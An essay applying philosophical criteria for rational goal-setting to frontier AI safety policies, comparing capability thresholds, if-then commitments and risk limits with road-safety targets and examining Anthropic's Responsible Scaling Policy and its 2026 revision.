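# Judging frontier AI safety goals by criteria for rational goal-setting

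## What makes a goal rational, and what AI safety goals look like

An AI safety goal is an aim meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Frontier AI companies, governments and campaign groups publish such goals. A company may promise stronger security once its models reach a certain level of ability. A legislature may set a training-run size above which extra duties apply, and campaigners may ask for a pledge that humans will always keep control. These goals differ in wording, ambition and how anyone could tell whether they had been met.

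A small philosophical literature bears on how to judge AI safety goals. It began when Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson asked, in *When is a goal rational?* (2005), which properties make a goal succeed. Their research group at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm later applied its criteria to Swedish environmental and transport policy. Nobody appears to have published work applying them to AI safety goals. Any verdict on such a goal therefore has to come from comparing its wording with the criteria, and others may dispute it.

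Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, mostly takes an agent's goals as given and looks for the most efficient means to achieve them. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, describes the underlying view that if actions are rational because they serve the agent's goals, then the goals themselves can be completely arbitrary, rather like tastes, and it makes no sense to call one of them rational. On this view, goals can be criticized only for being inconsistent. A government that aimed for both zero road deaths and some number above zero would be irrational on any account, but Rosencrantz notes that hardly any government does that.

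Wanting something is different from setting a goal. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, but a parliament that adopts fewer road deaths as a goal takes a further step to reduce them. We can then ask whether adopting the goal helps reduce road deaths. This is ordinary means-ends reasoning, so even someone who thinks ultimate ends are beyond criticism has no reason to object to it.

### Goals that further their own achievement

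Edvardsson and Hansson call a goal achievement-inducing if setting it furthers the state that it describes. A goal is rational, in their sense, if it performs this function well enough. Olsson (2014), in *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology*, puts the idea in terms of probability. As a first approximation, a goal G is achievement-inducing for an agent S just in case

P(S attains G | S sets G) > P(S attains G).

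The right-hand side is a weighted average of the probability that S attains G when S sets the goal and the probability when S does not. So if both cases had some chance of occurring, the inequality holds exactly when S is more likely to attain G with the goal than without it.

If nobody can fully attain a goal G, such as world peace, both sides of the formula are zero and G fails the test, however much good it does. Olsson therefore revises the definition so that partly attaining G, or merely getting closer to it, also counts.

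A further difficulty is that the formula, read literally, describes a correlation. Suppose the only companies that publish a pledge of strong safeguards are those already building them. Safeguards will then be more likely among companies that pledge, even if no pledge changed what any engineer did. Olsson's verbal condition is that setting the goal *increases* the probability, which is a causal claim. The causal reading is the one that matters to anyone deciding whether to set a goal.

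*What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009, the same Karin Edvardsson under her later name) describes two ways a goal can affect what people do. First, it can organise one agent's actions over time. Somebody who has resolved to submit a philosophy paper on Thursday stops considering a week's climbing in the mountains, because the goal rules that option out. Second, a goal can coordinate the actions of several people, as when a football team agrees on a strategy before a game. This can happen even without a formal agreement. In the First World War, German and French soldiers held their fire during meals, which both sides took at the same time. The trench example is relevant to AI developers because they are also rivals, and a shared aim may have to work among people who take no orders from each other.

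### What the agent knows, can do and wants

Management textbooks have long taught that goals should be "SMART": specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. Edvardsson and Hansson reach a similar list in a more principled way, by starting from what goal-directed action depends on. An agent's action depends on what she knows, can do and wants to do, and a goal can help or hinder her in each respect. Their criteria of precision and evaluability concern knowledge, approachability concerns ability, and motivity, a goal's power to make people want to work towards it, concerns the will.

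A precise goal leaves little doubt about what would count as reaching it. "Achieve a better society" is imprecise, because people with opposing views could all adopt it. A goal is evaluable if the people pursuing it can find out how close they are to reaching it. Olsson distinguishes two forms of evaluability, using the example of a traveller who intends to reach Geneva by the end of the day. She must be able to recognise Geneva when she gets there (end-state evaluability), and to tell on the way whether she is heading towards it and how far she has left to go (progressive evaluability). Progressive evaluability becomes more important as goals become more distant or difficult. People who know how close they are can correct their course, or revise a goal that has turned out too hard or too easy. Evaluability also lets outsiders hold someone accountable for a failure.

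Evaluability requires precision, but a precise goal may still be impossible to evaluate. If a goal is to reduce a pollutant to a specific level far below what any instrument can detect, no one will ever know whether the world has reached it. Imprecision is easy to mistake for a measurement problem. Rosencrantz found such a case in Vision Zero, Sweden's goal that traffic should kill or seriously injure no one. Deaths had fallen since its adoption, but serious injuries had not. Sweden had the statistics on both, but the goal gave no way to weigh them against each other because it didn't state how many injuries count for as much as a death.

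A goal is approachable if the agent can get closer to it than she is now. Becoming a wizard with real magical powers is not approachable. A perfectly just society probably can't be fully achieved either, but people can make a society more just than it is, so the criterion requires only that the agent can get closer to the goal. Olsson lists three dimensions of approachability: how close one can come, how certain one can be of coming that close, and how much one must give up to do so. The last is easily forgotten, but many goals are approachable only for someone prepared to give up nearly everything else.

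Motivity varies in intensity and in how long it lasts. Psychological studies suggest that people try harder when they are given specific and challenging goals than when they are told to do their best, and that they also try harder when they can check their progress. Motivity seems to have some content of its own, beyond what precision, evaluability and approachability produce together. For example, a country could aim to have the fewest road deaths in the European Union, or to cut road deaths by 15 per cent over five years. Given decent statistics, both goals are precise, but the first may well motivate people more because it turns safety into a contest, though this is an untested guess.

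The list may not be complete. Edvardsson Björnberg notes that management writers also want goals that a broad audience can understand, which is not the same as precision, and that people can revise as conditions change. The ability to revise goals will matter for AI, where a developer may write a goal about systems that do not yet exist.

### Four kinds of precision

Precision comes in several kinds, and the distinctions between them matter most when reading an actual policy. The goal of reducing road deaths has what Edvardsson and Hansson call directional precision, because the direction of change is clear. The amount is not, so one fewer death would satisfy the goal.

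The goal that nobody should die on the roads adds completive precision, a statement of how far to go. It still has no date, so no government can miss the deadline. The third version, that road deaths should fall by 5 per cent a year between 2020 and 2030, adds temporal precision. After ten years, annual deaths would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of the original number, a cut of about 40 per cent. If the measures in hand will cut deaths by only a fifth by 2030, a planner can tell in advance that they are too few.

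Swedish policy moved the main responsibility for road safety from individual road users to the "system designers", but it was then hard to say who these designers were or which of their activities the state should regulate. Later writers therefore added a fourth kind of precision, about responsibility.

| Wording of the goal | Which direction? | How far? | By when? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
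| Road deaths should fall. | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nobody should die on the roads. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Road deaths should fall by 5 per cent a year between 2020 and 2030. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The national road administration should cut road deaths by 5 per cent a year between 2020 and 2030. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lack of direction is the most serious gap in a goal, because the people pursuing it cannot tell whether they are getting closer to it or further away. How much the other gaps matter depends on circumstances. People who already know how to make roads safer can manage with a less precise goal than people who do not, and a goal that one body sets for another needs more precision than a goal someone sets for herself.

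### When the criteria pull apart

Other things being equal, a goal works better the more fully it meets each criterion, but a property that helps a goal guide action can weaken its power to motivate. Olsson repeats an example from Edvardsson and Hansson about a team with a season of twenty games. One version of the team's goal is to win twelve games by at least two goals and three more by at least one, and never to lose by more than one. The other is to beat all its opponents hands down. The first is far more precise, but Olsson judges the second plausibly more achievement-inducing, and therefore more rational, because it motivates better. No experiment supports this intuition about athletes, but the general point does not depend on how this particular team would respond.

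There is no agreed way to weigh the criteria against each other. Rosencrantz proposes only a minimal rule, that one goal is at least as rational as another if it does at least as well on all four. This rule doesn't rank two goals when each does better on some criterion, as with the two team goals. Rosencrantz therefore recommends using the criteria to find a goal's weaknesses and better ways to word it, rather than to rank goals.

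Organisations can sometimes avoid choosing between a motivating goal and a precise one by pairing a broad, inspiring goal with precise sub-goals that guide people's work. Specifying a broad goal through sub-goals is called operationalisation, and it succeeds only if the sub-goals serve the broad goal.

### Frontier models and the policies that cover them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of what such systems can do. Its generality is part of the safety problem. As a model becomes broadly skilled at programming or biology, it can also become able to write malicious software or help with a step in making a pathogen, even if its developer never intended this. The developer learns of these abilities by testing the model.

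A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from these models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites three prominent ones: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger security and deployment controls. Security controls mainly aim to stop thieves from copying the model, while deployment controls govern who may use it and for what. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Amazon's, for example, has thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations and for the automation of AI research.

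These documents centre on the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gave it a general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports his argument that such commitments let people prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether the risks are imminent. In the terms of the goal-setting literature, this is coordination between people. An engineer who expects dangerous models next year and a colleague who thinks they will never arrive can agree to the same commitment, because the colleague expects it to require nothing beyond preparation.

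According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually test what a model can do, add safeguards, and then analyse the remaining risk or write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. They often use red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find out where it fails.

Lawmakers have also set thresholds, but for training computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training computation far more easily than it can establish whether a model would help a terrorist, so these thresholds do very well on precision and evaluability. They do well partly because they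 measure training computation, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes as a proxy, instead of the ability people fear.

### An end-state, a limit and a trigger

The four criteria are useful for judging AI safety goals only once it is clear what kind of thing each goal is. Radiation protection illustrates three kinds. An employer whose staff work with radiation must keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, which is an end-state to pursue, and there may be more to do however low the doses already are. No worker may receive more than a fixed maximum dose, which is a limit not to cross. A reading above some lower figure obliges the employer to investigate, so that figure is a trigger for action. Nobody tries to reach the trigger, and a reading above it does not necessarily mean that anyone has done wrong.

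AI policy contains all three. The pledge to keep AI under human control describes an end-state, though one to maintain more than to reach. A rule barring companies from releasing any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe above a stated figure would be a limit. A capability threshold, as the frameworks use it, is a trigger. It could also serve as a limit if a developer promised never to build a model with that capability, but an if-then commitment allows the developer to continue with safeguards.

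The difference matters because only some of the criteria apply to a trigger on its own. Consider the threshold at which a model can meaningfully help novices to make a biological weapon. Precision and evaluability apply, because people need to know where the threshold lies and whether a model has reached it. Approachability and motivation don't apply until one adds the response that the threshold is supposed to trigger, because nobody adopted the threshold itself as a state to bring about.

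So the criteria have to apply to the whole conditional goal of having safeguard Y in place before any model has ability X. Developers can pursue that goal, and they can differ in how close they are to achieving it, how much it would cost them, and how much they care about it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* relays a related criticism, that a capability threshold does not by itself stop an AI system from going rogue and needs a safe operating limit alongside it. The first point is right, and applies to triggers in general. But the argument doesn't show that a separate limit is necessary, because a trigger tied to an adequate response may be enough. The five dimensions proposed for setting the limit (capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics) would also need much more detailed definitions before anyone could tell whether a system was within it.

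In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever Y is true or X is false. A developer can therefore keep a conditional commitment either by building the safeguard (Y) in time or by delaying the model to hold back the ability (X). The option to delay is a strength because it keeps the goal approachable even where nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard. But delay is expensive, which counts against the goal's motivity. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

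An easier way to make the conditional true is to set X so high that no model will reach it for years. Edvardsson Björnberg, who was not writing about AI, says that goals the agent would have achieved without adopting them "do not represent any real commitments" and miss the point of goal-setting. Similarly, an if-then commitment with a remote X can look demanding on paper without requiring anyone to do anything in the meantime.

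Timing is harder to handle here than with road deaths, because the deadline in a conditional goal is an event whose date nobody knows in advance. The model can acquire the ability, a tester can discover it, and the safeguard can start working at three different times. "Have Y before X" requires the safeguard to work before the model acquires the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an illustrative commitment that is looser. If testers find that a model could "meaningfully assist novices" in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will respond with "enhanced" security, restrictions on how it deploys the model, and live monitoring of use. Under that wording, the developer could start work on the safeguards after the discovery, some time after the ability appeared.

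It would be unfair to hold a one-sentence illustration to the standard of a finished policy, but assessing it is a good exercise. It clearly calls for more protection and makes the developer responsible. But it doesn't specify how much help is too much ("meaningfully") or how much security is enough ("enhanced"), and it sets no deadline for responding to the finding. A tighter version would define the novice and the amount of help, describe the attacker the security must withstand, require the safeguards to pass a test before the model reaches the threshold, and commit the developer to delay if they fail. These additions all make the goal easier to evaluate, but some also make it harder to meet and harder to win support for inside a company, so the criteria conflict in AI policy much as they did in the changing room.

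### What the criteria leave open

"Rational" is a strong word for what this framework measures. Edvardsson Björnberg acknowledges this in a footnote and invites readers who prefer a narrower use of the term to substitute "functional" or "successful". A functional goal is one that serves its purpose, which the criteria take as given.

Olsson gives the example of lifting one's hand. Once a healthy person has made this her goal, the chance that she will do it is very close to one. Unlike goals that would have come about anyway, which fail the probability test because setting them changes nothing, this goal passes easily. But it would be absurd for a theory to count hand-raising as more rational than getting a solid education for that reason. Olsson concludes that being achievement-inducing works best as a tie-breaker. People first select candidate goals on other grounds, and among those that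 are equally attractive they choose one that they are more likely to achieve if they set it as a goal.

Rosencrantz observes that a collective goal can be rational for some of the people it affects and irrational for others. The example given is of engineers who press for technical excellence in national transport policy because they enjoy expensive challenges. Similarly, a capability threshold might be rational for a company because it helps the company plan its spending and reassure its investors, but irrational for people outside the company who bear a risk they would never have accepted.

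The criteria also can't show whether a threshold is in the wrong place. A developer could define an ability exactly, test for it reliably, afford the safeguards and have the enthusiastic support of its staff, yet still set the threshold well beyond the point at which models become dangerous. Detecting that error requires evidence about the danger. A company's goal for advancing AI capabilities might even meet all four criteria better than any safety goal it has published. For example, the company might resolve to be the first to train a model that can replace its own research staff, by the end of next year. This goal has a direction, an end point, a date and a responsible party. The company could measure its progress every month, and ambitious engineers would want to work on it.

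## The case for precise, testable thresholds

A company's plans for building more capable AI usually include dates, budgets and test scores. If its safety goal is only to "take safety seriously", nobody in the company can show that safety work has fallen behind, though everyone can see when a product launch is late. Advocates of precise thresholds want safety goals to be just as definite. They think a developer should say in advance which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, what safeguards a model with those abilities needs, and what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready.

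The case for precise, testable thresholds rests partly on evidence that people achieve more with definite goals, and partly on an argument about accountability that would hold even if that evidence proved weak.

### Specific and difficult goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed goal-setting theory from experiments on how people perform tasks at work. They hold that a goal changes behaviour when it is specific and harder than what the person usually achieves. "Cut your hill-running time by seven seconds" is specific, whereas "do your best" lets each runner decide what her best is, even after the run.

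*Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) lists the results of earlier meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies. People with specific goals outperformed people with vague goals or none by 0.42 to 0.56 standard deviations, and people with difficult goals outperformed people with easy ones by 0.44 to 0.82. However, several of these meta-analyses included correlational studies, in which the people with difficult goals may simply have been more motivated.

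Epton and colleagues included only randomised trials in which the control group received the same treatment except for the goal. Across 141 papers and 16,523 people, setting a goal improved behaviour or performance by 0.34 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.41. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a goal did better than about 63 per cent of the people without one. The effect is small, but because the trials were randomised, there is good reason to think the goals caused it. The effect was larger for goals that were difficult, public or shared by a group. This is encouraging for published company policies, which are both public and shared, but the trials being compared also differed in other ways that could explain the larger effects.

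Locke and Latham found that performance rises with the difficulty of the goal until people reach the limit of their ability or lose commitment, and then levels off or falls. They also expect goals to improve performance less when a task is complex or resources are short. One review found that complexity weakened the effect of goals on individuals, but another found no such weakening for groups, perhaps because group members can pool their abilities.

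Two meta-analyses found that when experimenters gave people feedback as well as a goal, performance improved by a further 0.56 and 0.63 standard deviations over the goal alone. But reviews that only noted whether a study included feedback had mixed results. This evidence supports testable goals as well as specific ones, because a developer can give its staff feedback only if it can measure their progress.

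A company deciding whether to delay a valuable product is in a very different situation from a person trying to run faster or eat less unhealthy food. Road safety is a closer comparison, because public bodies set goals for preventing deaths and must get many other people to act.

### Targets for road deaths

Rune Elvik's 1993 study compared Norwegian counties that had set numerical road-safety targets with counties that had only qualitative ones, over the planning periods 1982–85 and 1986–89. The counties with numerical targets cut their accident rate per kilometre of travel by more, and those with the most ambitious targets cut it the most. Elvik examined several other possible explanations and found that none made much difference, but lacked the data to examine the rest.

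Wong, Sze and colleagues (2006), in *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, studied 14 countries that set such targets between 1981 and 1999. They compared the change in deaths after each country set its target with the change in a group of similar countries. Suppose deaths fall from 1,000 to 850 in the country with a target and from 1,000 to 950 in the comparison group. If the country had followed the comparison group, it would have had 950 deaths. Its 850 is about 10.5 per cent fewer, and only that difference could be due to the target.

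Road deaths fell in most of the countries with targets. WSP's *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), a consultancy report for the British transport department, gives the average reduction as 17.4 per cent across nine countries. But the estimate relied on a faulty test for deciding which countries belonged in each comparison group. *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets* (2011) corrected the test, and the estimate fell to 10.4 per cent. The update concludes that the original paper's main message stands. That is fair about the direction of the effect, but changing which countries counted as similar removed two-fifths of its estimated size.

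Neither design can show that the targets themselves saved lives. The Norwegian counties and the national governments chose whether to set targets, and those that cared most about road safety may have been more likely to set them and would probably have improved faster anyway. Governments also tend to announce targets alongside measures such as new speed cameras or safer junctions, and national statistics cannot separate the effect of the target from that of those measures. A country may also set a target after a few unusually bad years, when deaths would be likely to fall even without one.

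Wong and Sze (2010), in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable?*, found that the long-term trend improved in all seven of the countries with targets that they analysed. But they acknowledge that the targets may not have caused the improvement, and may instead have reflected the road authorities' commitment.

More recent figures have the same weakness. According to WSP, deaths fell by 23 per cent after 2010 in countries with targets and by 12 per cent in countries without them. The two groups had performed similarly before 2010, which is some evidence against the idea that the countries with targets had always been more committed. But only four countries in the comparison had no target, and one of them, Switzerland, had one of the largest reductions. WSP concludes that nobody can say whether targets have any effect on their own.

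The randomised trials establish a causal effect, but on individuals doing fairly simple tasks. The road studies cover the relevant kind of institution but don't establish causation. Together they make it more likely than not that a numerical goal helps a willing organisation. They provide much less evidence about an unwilling one, because hardly any of the counties or countries had a target forced on them.

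In *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, Sze, Wong and Lee examined 55 targets that 29 countries set between 1981 and 2009. The more ambitious targets, which called for cuts of 4.5 per cent a year or more, had about a ninth of the odds of success of easier ones (an odds ratio of 0.11). If an easier target had a 60 per cent chance of success, for example, a harder one would have a chance of about 14 per cent.

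This is compatible with Elvik's finding that the most ambitious counties did best, because the two studies measured different things. Sze and colleagues looked at whether countries hit their targets, while Elvik looked at how much safer the roads became. A country that aims to halve its road deaths and cuts them by 35 per cent has missed its target, but it has still done better than a country that aimed for 10 per cent and got there.

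Narrowly missing a road-safety target still saves most of the lives, but it is less clear that narrowly missing an AI safety goal still achieves most of the benefit. If a company's security stops nine out of ten attempts to steal a dangerous model, the remaining attempt still gives a thief the whole model. An if-then commitment addresses this by requiring the company to wait if it misses the goal.

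### Ability, test, safeguard, delay

Most later commitments of this kind follow the example of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted in September 2023. In a retrospective, Anthropic (2026) explains that the policy was meant to address risks that did not yet exist but might appear quickly. Language models were then little more than chatbots, and it was hard to say which safeguards later models would need, or when. The company therefore tied its safeguards to what models could do.

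The first step is to name a dangerous ability. "Good at hacking" is too broad, since it could describe a model that helps a student pass a computing course. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) shows how to narrow it with the example of someone deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might help people attack critical infrastructure. The attackers in the example are software developers who already work at a power station or similar site but have no training in cybersecurity. They can already program and know the site, so a model that helps with either adds little danger. But they lack the skill to move unnoticed from one computer to others across the network. The threshold is therefore a model that can write code that does this and will probably evade standard security software.

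Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, closely connected to the threat, and clear enough that experts who see the results can agree on whether the model has passed it. They consider this last property crucial, and say experts should debate the test while designing it rather than after seeing the result. By then, the company has paid for the training run and has customers waiting. A manager who would have accepted a cut-off of 50 per cent a year earlier now has strong reasons to look for flaws in the test if the model scores 55. Fixing the cut-off in advance ensures that nobody chose it to get this particular model released, though it may still be the wrong cut-off.

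Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one before. Level 2 covered existing models. The Level 3 deployment standard focused mainly on chemical and biological weapons, and on attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise. To meet it, the company built classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material.

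A company can also put in safeguards before it strictly needs them. This safety margin protects the company if a test misses a model's ability or finds it late. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes a way for outsiders to grade these frameworks from A to F, counts such a margin as a strength.

The last step is to delay the model's release, and in some cases stop its training, if the safeguard isn't ready. Without this step, work on the safeguard could slip while the launch went ahead. The delay means that the people who most want to launch also need the safeguard to work. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function", and it is probably the cleverest feature of the design, because it uses the commercial pressure that would otherwise push safety work aside.

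Anthropic also hoped that rivals would publish similar policies, in what it calls a race to the top, and that governments might later turn those policies into law. A model that reached a threshold would give the company evidence to show to governments and other developers, who might then require the same safeguards of everyone. This mattered most for the higher levels, where Anthropic expected that no company could build the necessary defences alone, such as those against misuse by the best-equipped states.

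Anthropic says its policy achieved some of its aims. The company switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy gave it a reason to develop them. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union have since moved towards requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks. The hoped-for agreement about the risks largely failed to appear, and in 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

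This history gives some support to the case for precision. Anthropic had described Levels 2 and 3 in detail and deliberately left Level 4 and above mostly undefined, and it carried out the part it had described in detail. But Level 3 was also cheaper and easier than anything above it, so the detail may not be the reason Anthropic carried it out.

### A limit stated as a probability

Some people want developers to go beyond capability thresholds and set a numerical limit on the probability of a harm of a given size over a given period. A capability threshold doesn't measure how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place, or define how much would be too much. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* points out that there is no universal standard for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer decides for itself.

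The rubric defines a catastrophe as 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars of economic damage, while admitting that these figures are somewhat arbitrary. Suppose that a regulator allows each developer to create at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the harm:

1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 death per year for each developer.

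With twelve developers at the limit, the expected toll is twelve deaths per year. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event over ten years is 1 − (0.9999)¹²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. People can then debate whether that specific risk is acceptable. The calculation also shows that the limit needs refining, because a sensible regulator would allow much smaller probabilities for larger harms. If the event killed a million people instead, the same probability would mean 100 expected deaths per year for each developer.

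A numerical limit on added risk helps to decide where a capability threshold belongs, which the criteria for rational goals cannot do. Suppose that ten groups a year will try to make a biological weapon that could kill 10,000 people, and that the developer may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance that one of them succeeds. Then its model may add no more than about 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. "Meaningfully assist" can then be defined as exceeding that limit, though testers would struggle to apply the definition.

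A numerical limit can also cover the combined risk from several dangers, while capability thresholds treat each danger separately. A model might stay below a company's thresholds for biology, hacking and three other dangers, and still carry a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe from each. The combined chance would be about 1 in 4,000, well over the regulator's limit.

In 2024, AI governance researcher Leonie Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define such risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. The non-profit SaferAI published a more demanding version in 2025. Under its framework, a developer first sets a quantified tolerance for risk, then derives from it both the test results that should trigger action and the standard that the safeguards must meet.

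Gekker and colleagues also prefer to base decisions on capability thresholds, for a good reason. Experts can settle most disputes about what a model did in a test by looking at the results. To settle whether the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000, they would have to agree on how many people want to build weapons and how often such people fail, and they might still be unable to verify so small a probability. They would also be having this argument just when the company wanted to release the model. Using the risk estimate earlier, to choose the capability threshold, keeps most of its benefits and moves the argument to a time when less depends on the outcome.

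### Why expertise is not enough

Good engineers might reply that they don't need precise, testable thresholds. Edvardsson and Hansson accept that people who already know how to achieve something can manage with a less precise goal, and a developer's safety staff know its models better than anyone who wrote a policy two years earlier. A threshold fixed in 2023 may suit a model from 2026 very badly. The engineers might therefore propose that developers hire the best people and let them use their judgement.

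This is useful advice on how to find the right safeguard, but the public also needs to know whether the company did what its experts thought necessary. Suppose a company promises "appropriate safeguards" and releases a model, and a critic says the safeguards were too weak. The company answers that its experts considered them appropriate. The critic cannot test that answer without knowing as much as the experts do and seeing everything they saw.

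Suppose a company promises to delay any release until its classifiers block 95 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. If they block 80 per cent and the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its promise, and a journalist or judge who knows no biology can see that. A vague promise cannot be shown to be broken, so it gives outsiders very little to rely on.

Precision also helps the experts. With a written threshold, a safety researcher who thinks a launch should wait can point to the test result and the company's own policy. Otherwise she would have to set her judgement against that of a senior manager, who may also be an expert and who decides whether she is promoted.

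Precise promises also help people tell careful companies from careless ones. A careless company can promise "appropriate safeguards" as easily as a careful one, so the public can't use that promise to distinguish them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* warns of "safety washing", in which companies make their policies sound better than they are. A promise to delay a release if a specified test goes badly is much riskier for a careless company, because it is more likely to have to keep it. The main weakness of the road-safety studies is that the governments that set numerical targets may mostly be ones that were already committed. If so, a numerical target is evidence of commitment, even if it has no other effect.

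Accountability also requires a responsible party. The European Commission's *Do targets work?* describes road-safety targets as an efficient way to define each level of government's responsibilities. A developer's policy can do the same by naming the person who decides whether a model has passed a threshold and the person who can stop its release.

Precise thresholds work only if outsiders can see the test results, and a company may choose a test that it expects its models to pass. It can also change the policy, as Anthropic did. But when a company weakens a precise commitment, anyone can compare the old and new text and ask why the number changed, whereas a company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could lower its standards without changing the text.

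## The case for goals that a company can reach on its own

A precise promise is of little use if the company cannot keep it. Advocates of realistic goals therefore also require attainability, which means that the agent can reach the goal in full. This is stricter than approachability, which requires only that the agent can get closer to it. As Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) explains in *Utopian Goals*, the usual view is that it is unreasonable to adopt a goal that nobody can achieve and that gives no help in choosing what to do. She also cautiously defends some unattainable goals.

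An unattainable goal can also harm an organisation internally. If engineers believe they cannot build a required safeguard in time, they may stop trying, or spend a year on an approach that is unlikely to work when ordinary improvements would have done more good. A company that publicly misses one goal will also find it harder to persuade anyone, including its own staff, that it means to reach the others.

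### Attainable by whom?

Whether a goal is attainable depends on who is trying to reach it. In the strict sense, a goal is within an agent's power if the agent has some course of action that reaches it whatever everyone else does. The captain of a fishing boat can throw back young fish whatever the other boats do. She can't restore the stock of fish by herself, though all the captains together could.

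A frontier developer is in a similar position. It can keep the risk from its own models low, if necessary by not building them, but it can't keep the total risk from AI low, because that also depends on its rivals. On this view, a company should promise what it can do alone and treat the rest as a joint goal for governments and the whole industry.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic took this view when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready.

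Anthropic gave several reasons. It had met its Level 3 standard alone and at reasonable cost, but it thought the safeguards for higher levels might prove impossible without collective action. For example, it cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on the theft of AI models. RAND's highest security level, SL5, requires a company to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, which RAND calls "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Finally, the results of Anthropic's tests were too ambiguous to support a strong public case for action.

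Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The RAND report and the argument about competition support different conclusions. The RAND report concerns whether a company can build a certain safeguard. But Anthropic could also have kept its old promise by pausing, so the promise was strictly attainable even if SL5 was not. Anthropic's real objection was that keeping the promise might make the world more dangerous, which is a reason to think the goal undesirable rather than unattainable. The RAND quotation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the strictest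 security Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, one level below SL5.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Three of its four thresholds show how these plans and recommendations differ.

| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation to all frontier developers |
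|---|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its Level 3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| significantly help better-resourced groups to make new and more destructive weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early | Make the same argument for these better-resourced groups, probably with security at about SL4 |
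| automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse its AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish the findings | Make the argument even for attackers backed by leading states, and show that neither insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

In the first row, the two columns are nearly the same, since Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They differ greatly in the last row, where Anthropic plans to carry out certain activities but recommends that developers achieve a certain result. Similarly, a landlord can promise to inspect the wiring every year or promise that the building will not burn down. The tenants care about the second promise, but only the first is entirely within the landlord's power.

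Besides helping with money, collective action would reduce the threats that developers have to defend against. The level of security that Anthropic recommends depends on which attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. Whenever a developer or state joined, the other members would no longer need to treat it as a threat. The group might therefore be able to reach the goal even if no member got better at security.

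Anthropic also made some promises that depend on what its rivals do. They apply when it has, or is about to have, a model that reaches the research threshold in the last row. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match their standard and delay until it does. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

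Anthropic can keep these conditional promises on its own, because each concerns only its own response. But suppose two developers each promise to be safe if the other is. They both keep their promises if both are safe or if neither is. Such promises remove the fear of being the only one to hold back, but they don't commit anyone to act first. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions hold, which makes the promises hard to evaluate.

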